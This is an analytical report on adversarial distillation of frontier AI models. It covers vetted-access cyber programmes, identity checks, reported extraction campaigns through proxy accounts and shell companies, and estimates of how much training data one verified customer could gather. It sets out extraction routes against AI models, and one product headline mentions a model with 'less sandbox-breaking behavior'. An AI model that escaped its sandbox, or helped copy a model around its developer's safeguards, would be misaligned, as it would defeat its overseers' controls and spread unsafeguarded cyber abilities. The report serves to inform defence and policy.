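# Distillation of frontier AI models through vetted customer accounts

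## Distillation, model outputs and vetted access

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute concerns outsiders who distil a model without its developer's permission. During 2026 the leading American developers began to reserve some of their most capable systems for organisations whose identity they had checked. AI companies call this kind of check know-your-customer, or KYC, a term borrowed from banking. Whether it hinders copying depends on what a copier needs from a model and what a checked customer receives.

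### What a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a developer sends a teacher model this prompt: "This function should add up a list of prices, but it always leaves out the first one. Fix it." The teacher returns the corrected line and an explanation that the loop starts at position one, while the programming language counts from zero. The developer saves the prompt and reply as a pair. In training, the student model receives the prompt and predicts the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the student's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the teacher's token slightly more probable. One pair changes almost nothing, but with enough pairs covering enough different bugs, the student starts to fix bugs that appear in none of them.

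The student model's developer never accesses the teacher model's weights. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that this sort of distillation "simply means prompting an AI model to generate outputs" that can serve as another model's training data. Securing the teacher's weights therefore does not prevent it.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, describes how a teacher model's outputs can be used at different stages of training. The most familiar use is imitation, in which the teacher writes worked solutions for the student to copy. The teacher can also create new tasks and scenarios, which matter because the supply of text on the internet is finite. It can clean the developer's existing data by finding duplicates, junk and subtle errors of reasoning. It can also grade the student's own attempts for reinforcement learning,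 in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Almost any program can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a student has moved an entire codebase into another programming language with every feature still working.

When the teacher is used for cleaning and grading, its output may be a single word or a score, and the student may never be trained on a sentence the teacher wrote. So someone copying a model does not always want long, polished answers.

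Before it replies, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, and the record of those steps is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. For the pricing bug, the model might list three possible causes in its trace, test each and rule out two, then give only the fix in its reply. Developers now mostly hide these traces or show a summary. OpenAI's post *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, explains that traces can hold information the final answer omits, which makes them especially valuable as training data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an organised attempt to extract them.

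Customers can still see the model's ordinary output, which includes answers, summaries of its reasoning, and tool calls (requests to run a program, search a database or edit a file). Paying customers receive this output through normal use, whereas extracting a hidden reasoning trace requires getting past the developer's defences. The argument about vetted customers therefore rests mainly on how much a student model can learn from ordinary output alone.

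Distillation is authorised when the developer of the teacher model permits it and adversarial when the developer does not. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, defines authorised distillation more narrowly, as distillation within one company or from an open model whose licence allows it. Engineers inside a company can train the student model not only on the teacher's text but also on its internal activations or the probabilities it assigned to every possible next token, while outsiders usually have only the outputs. The Forum's definition leaves out customers who buy distillation as a service, even though they have the developer's permission. OpenAI, for example, has sold enterprise customers tools for making custom-trained versions of its models, as CNAS notes.

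CNAS uses "adversarial" more narrowly, only for extraction on behalf of foreign adversaries. This fits the best-known allegations, such as Anthropic's report, cited by Toner, that three Chinese firms used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. It fits the rest of the industry less well. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by a developer of the open Olmo models, describes distillation through closed commercial services as a long-standing grey area and mentions that xAI, an American company, turned out to have been distilling from OpenAI. A definition based on the developer's permission covers both American and Chinese competitors.

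However, the text of a request does not show whether the sender has permission to distill the model. The request to fix the pricing function is identical whether it comes from a shopkeeper, a licensed distiller or a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people also use every method on its list for benign purposes, and that this makes detection hard.

### Tenants, keys and quotas

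Companies that build on a model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. A company's account on the service is called a tenant, and it includes all of the company's users and access keys. An access key is a long secret string that software attaches to each request to identify which tenant to bill.

An API key identifies an account, but often not a particular person. A bank with four thousand programmers can have a single account, and all of them can use an internal tool that relies on one key. Unless the bank passes on more information, the provider may be unable to tell which programmer, contractor or automated job sent a request.

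Each tenant also has a quota, a limit on how much it can use the model in a given time, such as a number of tokens per minute. Large firms need large quotas for ordinary work.

Some customers get access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all resell other companies' models through their clouds. For example, a request to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Amazon's service goes to Amazon. CNAS points out that the model's developer may then see little or none of the traffic. As a result, one company can vet the customer while another monitors the requests.

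### Who is admitted, and to what

Anthropic set the pattern on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it wanted to give defenders a head start before such abilities spread. Nolan (2026), reporting for *Fortune* that day, described the same worry about large AI-driven cyberattacks.

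In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

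According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), a US export order that month shut down other versions of Mythos, but some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept the preview; ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. By 27 June the government had allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026).

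On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another scheme of about the same age, which had relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the merged scheme's three tiers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the conditions of entry. Anthropic expected many companies to qualify for the lowest tier and aimed to answer applicants within days.

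OpenAI similarly restricted access to models trained for security work, releasing the first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted professionals in April. By November, it had a programme called Daybreak with a defensive side, Blue, and an offensive side, Red, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*. Riley adds that Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first.

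| Programme and tier | Who can get in | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams at businesses, nonprofits, universities and public bodies; open-source maintainers; individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident investigation, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | In-house and government red teams (staff who attack systems, with permission, to test them) and security-testing firms; no individuals | The same, plus authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks |
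| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls, reviewed with the US government; former Glasswing members | The fewest blocks on cyber work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual security researchers doing defensive work | Early access to GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved customers doing penetration testing and red teaming, with a separate group for defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber for a select few first |

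An Anthropic test of Claude Opus 5.5 illustrates how access tiers affect what users can do with the same model. Under each set of filters, the model made five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber operations. For users outside the programme, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they intervened at some point in 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, Help Net Security reports.

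That detail matters a good deal for copying, because by November both companies were selling their leading general models to nearly anyone. OpenAI began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in stages on 3 September, the date of Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*. According to the company's launch announcement, a limited set of organisations would get access first and paying ChatGPT subscribers some days later. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers from launch, with stricter default limits on cyber work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that those limits hinder some legitimate research.

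Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos "are the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations apply for Mythos through the cyber programme or a parallel one for the life sciences. Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic extended access to verified security teams in the American public sector who work in Amazon's government cloud. An account owner or administrator applies on the team's behalf, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*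 (2026).

In April, it was roughly true of Mythos Preview that developers reserved their strongest models for vetted customers. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly restricting who could use a model for dangerous work. A rival that wanted general coding or reasoning ability could get much of it from the generally available version.

### Preventing misuse and preventing copying

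The entry rules make sense as protection against misuse. In effect, they require applicants to defend important systems and have the right to test them. Anthropic did not mention distillation in either of its Glasswing announcements, in April and June. Several launch partners, including Google and Microsoft, train their own AI models, so it is very unlikely that the programme was designed to keep the model away from other developers. Their inclusion is not evidence that any of them copied anything.

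The measures against copying that the companies describe are mostly separate from vetted access. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's strongest protections against distillation as a feature of Fable, the openly sold version, and treats admission to Mythos separately. OpenAI lists model training, classifiers, API protections and investigations of coordinated extraction. Some conditions of vetted access may also hinder copying, though that isn't their purpose. For example, requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks by default, which helps against an outsider with a stolen key but does little to stop an approved customer from saving the replies.

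The two aims overlap in one respect, because a student model can acquire a teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. This is why OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum treat copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Anyone who copied Mythos's cyber skills into a model without safeguards could make them available to people Anthropic would have turned away.

Misuse filters are designed to detect dangerous requests, but a customer copying a model may not need to make any. OpenAI warns that a second model trained on many benign outputs from coding and defensive security work may gain skills that are also useful to attackers. A verified customer could therefore collect a training set while doing only the work its access tier permits, without triggering any alerts about cyberattacks. The number of customers who could do this is likely to grow. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations,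 and by June Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Knowing who all these customers are may not stop them from copying the model.

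## What an identity check proves and which distillers it stops

If a payments company in Dublin applies for a restricted model to look for flaws in its own software, the model's developer might want to know who the company is, who owns it, what it is permitted to do with the model, what it says it will do, and what it actually does. An identity check covers who the company is and sometimes who owns it.

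Incorporation papers and a director's passport can establish who the company is. Ownership is harder to establish, because a chain of shareholders can run through several countries and many registers record whatever the owners declare. Permission depends on contract and law. The developer's terms govern what the company may do with the replies, and a system's owner decides who may test it for flaws. Checking the application form shows only what purpose the company declared, and perhaps whether that purpose fits its business.

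The end use happens later, on the customer's own computers, where the developer can't see it. A company could pass every check honestly in January and decide in June to train a model on the replies it had saved, and all its documents would still be correct.

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its more advanced models through the API. Someone at the organisation had to present a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check ties an account to a real person, but it does not by itself establish who owns the organisation or what its programmers do with the models' answers.

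Anthropic's rules also cover location and ownership. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that Anthropic tightened the rule on subsidiaries in September 2025 to exclude companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions. So a Chinese lab's subsidiary in Singapore passes an address check but fails an ownership check. An independent company in Singapore that sells its saved Claude replies to the same lab passes both checks, as would an American competitor such as xAI.

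### The campaigns reported in 2026

Most of the public evidence about adversarial distillation concerns people who lied about who they were. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges it had found to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs used commercial proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

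Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers and covers seven Chinese labs. Operators affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, ran the largest campaign Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and showing them the replies as if Kimi had written them. Over ten days, 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan, relayed almost 300,000 requests. Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, so those ten days gave it at most 300,000 exchanges to train on.

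The campaign OpenAI disclosed at the end of September targeted hidden reasoning traces. It began at low volume on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July OpenAI logged 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users. Its investigators then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI said it had fully disrupted by 28 July, according to a wire report in The Tribune. The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI did not give a success rate or say which models the operators had targeted, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

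| Who, according to the developer | Period | Volume observed | Accounts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 | Anthropic, February |
| Companies and researchers | Reported early 2026 | Over 100,000 requests | No figure | Google, via The Decoder |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | Over 400,000 exchanges | Over 1,500 | Anthropic, September |
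| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges | Over 3,500 at the peak | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million exchanges | 5,380 in the ten-day relay | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June and July | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 273 in one ten-day operation | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million exchanges | No figure | Anthropic, September |
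| A core cluster linked to Moonshot; others unknown | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 requests | Over 4,000 users, in a related cluster of over 15,000 | OpenAI, via The Tribune |

The accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about 56 requests each over the ten days, while Alibaba's averaged up to about 850 a day at the peak. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much a lab collected, though a better one of how many false identities the lab or its supplier had to maintain.

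### How far to trust the attributions

Anthropic has explained more than OpenAI about how it identified the labs. In February it cited network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These would be strong matches, but Anthropic did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them.

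OpenAI offered much less evidence. Its post contains no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company declined to share more "for security reasons", according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI was unsure whether a single actor was behind the activity. It linked only a core cluster, whose size it did not give, to people associated with Moonshot, so it would be wrong to attribute all 15,000 users to Moonshot.

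The American government has since made similar accusations. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and dating the earliest campaigns to late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying Beijing ordered them.

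The accusations now come from the agencies that issued the advisory as well as from companies with a product to protect. It is unclear how independent the advisory is, because the requests are recorded in the developers' logs and the agencies may well have relied on those logs for part of their account.

Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. None of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's questions about it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and China's Commerce Ministry said they had "no factual or legal basis".

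Anthropic has its own reasons to publicise these campaigns. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, it competes with cheaper Chinese models, and in February it used the campaigns to argue for chip export controls. Its exact counts are best read as one party's figures in a dispute. Still, two developers and three agencies have separately named Moonshot, and Anthropic describes the matching metadata in enough detail that an innocent explanation for all of it seems unlikely.

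### How a check makes a ban last

If most known distillers used false identities, better identity checks address the route that developers report most often. The checks help largely by making bans harder to evade. Where anyone can register with an email address and a payment card, a banned operator can simply open another account. Anthropic observed this in the proxy networks it studied. It later reported that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

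An identity check lets the provider ban the person or company behind an account, so the operator needs another person or company to come back. Under OpenAI's original rule, one person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. If each of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay had needed its own verified organisation, the network would have used up 5,380 people's documents in a single quarter. That is possible, because criminals steal documents and some people will lend theirs for money, but it would cost far more than getting 5,380 email addresses.

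Even an imperfect identity check could hurt this trade. Okta found resellers offering access at 70 to 90 per cent below subscription prices, and named fraudulent registration as one reason the market is thriving. Okta sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation. Still, such large discounts suggest that resellers pay very little for their accounts, and a business that relies on thousands of nearly free accounts is sensitive to a small rise in the price of each one.

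If identities were scarcer, a distiller would also have fewer accounts, so it would have to collect less data or push more traffic through each account. Either outcome helps the provider. Anthropic says it already tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation, so it can act against the whole operation at once. It also uses identity checks selectively. When it sees signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify who they are and ban those who fail.

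These checks work only if every route to the model has a comparable one. According to The Next Web, the advisory describes requests that passed through cloud providers and through aggregators that removed identifying metadata, and operators who switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. OpenAI made a related complaint to a US House committee about DeepSeek employees and third-party routers, according to the legal and security site Just Security. A developer gains little from checking its direct customers carefully if a reseller lets the people that developer would reject sign up with a stolen card. Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies that had correctly passed the check.

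### Special programmes and shell companies

Anthropic reported in February that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup programmes. This is a concern for anyone who would rely on vetted programmes, because these pathways offer applicants something based on who they claim to be. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for all three.

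Anthropic did not publish how many of the 24,000 accounts came through each programme, or what applicants had to show. The most likely explanation is that the checks were light, since such programmes often require little more than a university email address or a company website. If so, the episode supports stricter checks and does not show that strict checks fail.

But it involves the same sort of people that the new cyber programmes want to admit, including individual researchers. A bank can produce audited accounts and a list of directors, while a graduate student who finds software flaws at weekends may have only a passport and a web page. Rules strict enough to stop every impostor would also turn away some real researchers.

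Tightening those three programmes did not stop the copying. Between May and July, Anthropic counted more than nine times as many exchanges from Alibaba alone as it had reported for all three labs in February. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's detection may have improved and the reports don't cover equal periods.

False names were not the weak point in two of the September cases. In one, according to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had built it to collect users' exchanges with the models. A shell company can have genuine incorporation papers and a genuine director. If this one applied for an account, a document check would correctly identify it, but connecting it to MiniMax would require investigating its ownership beyond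 what it declared.

The other case involved SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. People had used Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. SenseTime did not need an account to get these transcripts, so checking its identity would have made no difference. The application that logged the conversations may have been a properly registered customer, though Anthropic does not say. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a vetted customer leaking training data.

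### The correctly identified customer

The argument about vetted access concerns an enterprise that gives its real name, passes an honest check, receives a restricted model and then distils it. Anthropic's two reports and the published accounts of OpenAI's July campaign describe no such case. All seven labs in the September report targeted generally available models, and Anthropic said it had observed no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

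Such cases are probably rare. Anthropic's restricted programme is still new, and a hospital or a power company has little use for a frontier model of its own. A company that has given its real name also has more to lose, since the developer knows whom to sue and cut off.

Distillers may also have had no need to target Mythos. Zhipu first tried to distill Fable's cyber abilities and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. A lab that behaves like this will not target Mythos while an easier model is good enough. The lack of attempts on Mythos is therefore weak evidence of how well the vetting would stop a lab determined to get access.

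But such cases could also exist without anyone noticing. Much of the evidence that Anthropic has published came from the deception: shared payment methods across supposedly separate accounts, traffic that led back to a banned lab, and thousands of accounts acting together. An enterprise using its own account from its own offices would produce none of this. The only remaining evidence would be the content and volume of its requests, and Anthropic's hallmarks of distillation, such as very large numbers of similar prompts on a narrow subject, can also appear in a big customer's ordinary work.

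Providers may also publicize some cases more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI had strong reasons to announce that they had caught foreign rivals using fake accounts. A provider that suspected one of its own enterprise customers might prefer to send a lawyer's letter and keep the matter private.

So the absence of cases is weak evidence that vetted customers don't distil. It is weakest for the largest customers, because a company that legitimately sends millions of requests a month could save the replies for training without sending any extra requests.

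## How much useful training data one verified customer can obtain

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, points out that anyone who can see a model's output, including a legitimate customer, can turn it into training data. This is one reason he thinks nobody could enforce a ban on distillation. How much this matters depends on how many replies one company can get within its normal allowance and how much a student model can learn from them.

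### Where the token estimates come from

The usual estimate for the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 is 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, calculated it in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* by assuming that each exchange with Claude used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and multiplying by the roughly 16 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax.

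The length of an exchange is therefore a guess. The two labs were largely after agentic coding, where the model reads files, runs programs and writes long stretches of code. The guess is reasonable for that work but would be far too high for a request to shorten an email.

For comparison, Lambert says that the dataset for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a student model copies worked solutions, held 20 billion tokens, and that making it ten times larger would have been very reasonable. So a lab could use even 200 billion tokens.

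CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with a much smaller number, 6.4 billion tokens, which is what the research group Epoch AI estimated for the fine-tuning set of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025. Even split among the three labs, CNAS argues, the extracted tokens would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". The arithmetic gives less than that. Equal shares would be 8 to 21 times R1's set, and the shares were very unequal:

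| Lab | Exchanges Anthropic reported | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | Compared with R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |

Lambert thought DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, while the other two labs had enough to improve theirs meaningfully.

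The 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set also understate what it takes to build a model like R1, because they leave out the pretraining of DeepSeek's own large base model and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

### A company of 10,000 people

A hypothetical company with 10,000 staff, each making 20 exchanges with a model every working day, would generate 200,000 exchanges a day and 16 million in 80 working days, or about four months. This one ordinary company would match the number of exchanges in the February campaigns, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

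The comparison no longer holds when the data is measured in tokens instead of exchanges. If the average reply is 500 tokens long, a little under 400 words, the staff receive 100 million tokens a day and 8 billion in 80 days. That is about 5 per cent of the low end of Lambert's range and 2 per cent of the high end. At this pace the company would need six years to reach the low end, 150 billion tokens, and 16 years to reach the high end, 400 billion. It would reach R1's 6.4 billion in 64 working days, but only if a meeting summary counts as much as a worked solution to a hard problem.

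If 1,000 of the staff are programmers who use a coding agent, with 20 exchanges a day of 10,000 tokens each, they alone receive 200 million tokens a day. That raises the company's total to 290 million a day, and at that rate it reaches 150 billion tokens in about two years.

Some organisations use far more than this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of its models a day in October 2026, at API list prices. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. If output costs $20 per million tokens, an assumed but plausible price for a leading model, all the replies in the example office before the programmers got their agents would cost $2,000 a day, which is less than the median OpenAI researcher's usage.

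At the same assumed price, 6.4 billion tokens cost $128,000, and 150 to 400 billion cost $3 million to $8 million. A hundred people who each used as much as the median OpenAI researcher would spend $3 million in 13 working days.

However, they would end up with fewer than 150 billion tokens to train on. Part of an agent's bill covers input, the files and earlier messages that the model rereads at each step. Customers also pay for reasoning they never see, which O'Shei (2026) complains about in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens may also include hidden reasoning, in which case the labs kept less than his estimate suggests.

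OpenAI's researchers are also among the heaviest users. A software company that runs coding agents all day might use nearly as much, but a hospital or a water company would not.

Cost is a weak barrier to distillation for any firm that could afford to train a large model. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures that raise this cost are unlikely, on their own, to remove the incentive to distill.

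A customer's quota could be a stronger barrier. Providers publish standard limits for ordinary accounts, but large customers usually negotiate their own, so the published limits are less informative than the quota a distiller would need. Collecting 150 billion tokens in 80 days of continuous use would require about 1.3 million output tokens a minute. Collecting 400 billion would require about 3.5 million a minute, and 6.4 billion only about 56,000.

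The example office, without its coding agents, averages about 210,000 tokens a minute over an eight-hour day. Its quota has to be higher than that, or the service would refuse requests at busy times. Suppose the quota is double the average, at 420,000 a minute. Someone who used all of it day and night could draw about 600 million tokens a day, of which the staff need 100 million. The remaining 500 million a day would add up to 6.4 billion tokens in 13 days and 150 billion in 300 days. The staff's own conversations therefore fall far short of the largest estimates, but the spare capacity could reach the bottom of the range within a year if nobody stopped its use.

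The replies that staff receive for their work cover whatever they needed, with a great deal of repetition. A distiller using spare capacity can choose every question. CNAS notes that a developer who chooses what to ask, and how often, can target particular skills.

A distiller has to buy each answer only once, although training on it costs money every time. According to Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that when an American model solves a difficult problem, a team can keep the answer and train on it repeatedly.

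### What ordinary output teaches

All of this would matter little if developers had already removed the valuable part of the data by hiding reasoning traces. In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI tested how much difference the traces make. Every training run started from the same pretrained student model. Some students learned only from the teacher's ordinary output, while others had access to its exact reasoning traces.

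The teacher model did coding and defensive security tasks, and the training data included examples from a teacher model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. OpenAI was concerned that benign outputs can pass on attack skills, so it tested the student models on cybersecurity benchmarks.

After supervised fine-tuning, the students with exact traces generally did better. OpenAI then gave the students additional reinforcement learning, which O'Shei describes as lightweight, and tested them at different inference budgets. An inference budget is the amount of computing a model may use on a question, which largely determines how long it can reason before answering.

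Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage of the exact traces persisted at higher budgets. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* adds that the student with exact traces was ahead only at the largest budget OpenAI tested, and that the other student did better with less computing. O'Shei leaves this out, so his summary gives the false impression that the exact traces were better at every budget.

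The reversal probably happens because long traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps when its token budget is large but hurts when the budget runs out halfway through a problem. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) describes a related problem in which students trained on long traces tend to become verbose.

Griot and colleagues collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teacher models and had other models shorten them to between 9 and 21 per cent of their original length. This cut the number of training tokens to between 12 and 30 per cent of the original. Students trained on the shortened traces produced outputs 3 to 19 times shorter. The same solution might therefore take 10,000 tokens in one dataset and 2,000 in another, so token counts measure a dataset's content only loosely. The reductions do not by themselves show that a student learns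 as much from the shortened traces.

The reasoning summaries that customers see are also shortened traces, but they may not work as well for training. Providers write them for human readers, while Griot and colleagues made theirs for training. Tool calls may be the more useful part of ordinary output. Even when a coding agent's reasoning is hidden, a customer can see much of its method for fixing a bug, including which files it opened, what it changed, which test failed and what it tried next.

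OpenAI interprets its results as suggesting that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The fine-tuning results and the result at the largest budget support this. The results at smaller budgets are more worrying where vetted customers are concerned, because the student that did better at those budgets had learned only from material that any paying customer receives.

But the study was designed to measure how much the traces add. The two students might have performed similarly because both learned a lot from the teacher or because neither did. A third student, trained with the same reinforcement learning but no teacher, would be needed to tell which. OpenAI also ran the study on its own models and looked only at cybersecurity. The study is decent evidence that the remaining output is still useful when traces are hidden, but it doesn't show how useful.

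### Copying one narrow skill

A student model can improve at one kind of task with very little data. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington made a model called s1 by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully chosen questions, with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. HackerNoon's *Can a Powerful AI Model Be Built on a Budget?* reports that the training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and cost less than $50. The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics.

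The staff of the example office make 1,000 exchanges in under two and a half minutes.

The s1 experiment used reasoning traces, though, which Gemini showed to users at the time. Google soon hid them, probably to prevent distillation, according to Interconnects. Judging by OpenAI's fine-tuning results, a customer who repeated the experiment today with ordinary output might well get less from it.

Qwen had also already learned a great deal of mathematics. A thousand examples can't teach the subject to a model that lacks it, and they most likely taught Qwen to work for longer and check its steps. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, distinguishes the early stages of training, which provide general abilities and knowledge of a field, from post-training, which draws out particular behaviour, such as reasoning through a maths problem. Small datasets suit post-training, but a few thousand examples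 will probably fail to teach a skill that depends on facts missing from the student's earlier training.

The researchers also used a technique that needed no teacher data or further training. When the finished model was about to stop working on a question, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it reason for longer. This alone raised its score on a well-known American mathematics exam from 50 to 57 per cent. Some of what looks like successful copying therefore comes from the student's developer rather than the teacher's data.

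Another experiment used somewhat more data and a teacher model that hid its reasoning. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them, according to Clubic's account of the Reuters investigation. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The size of the set shows how much data a capable team thought worth collecting, which is weaker evidence of the data's usefulness than a test score.

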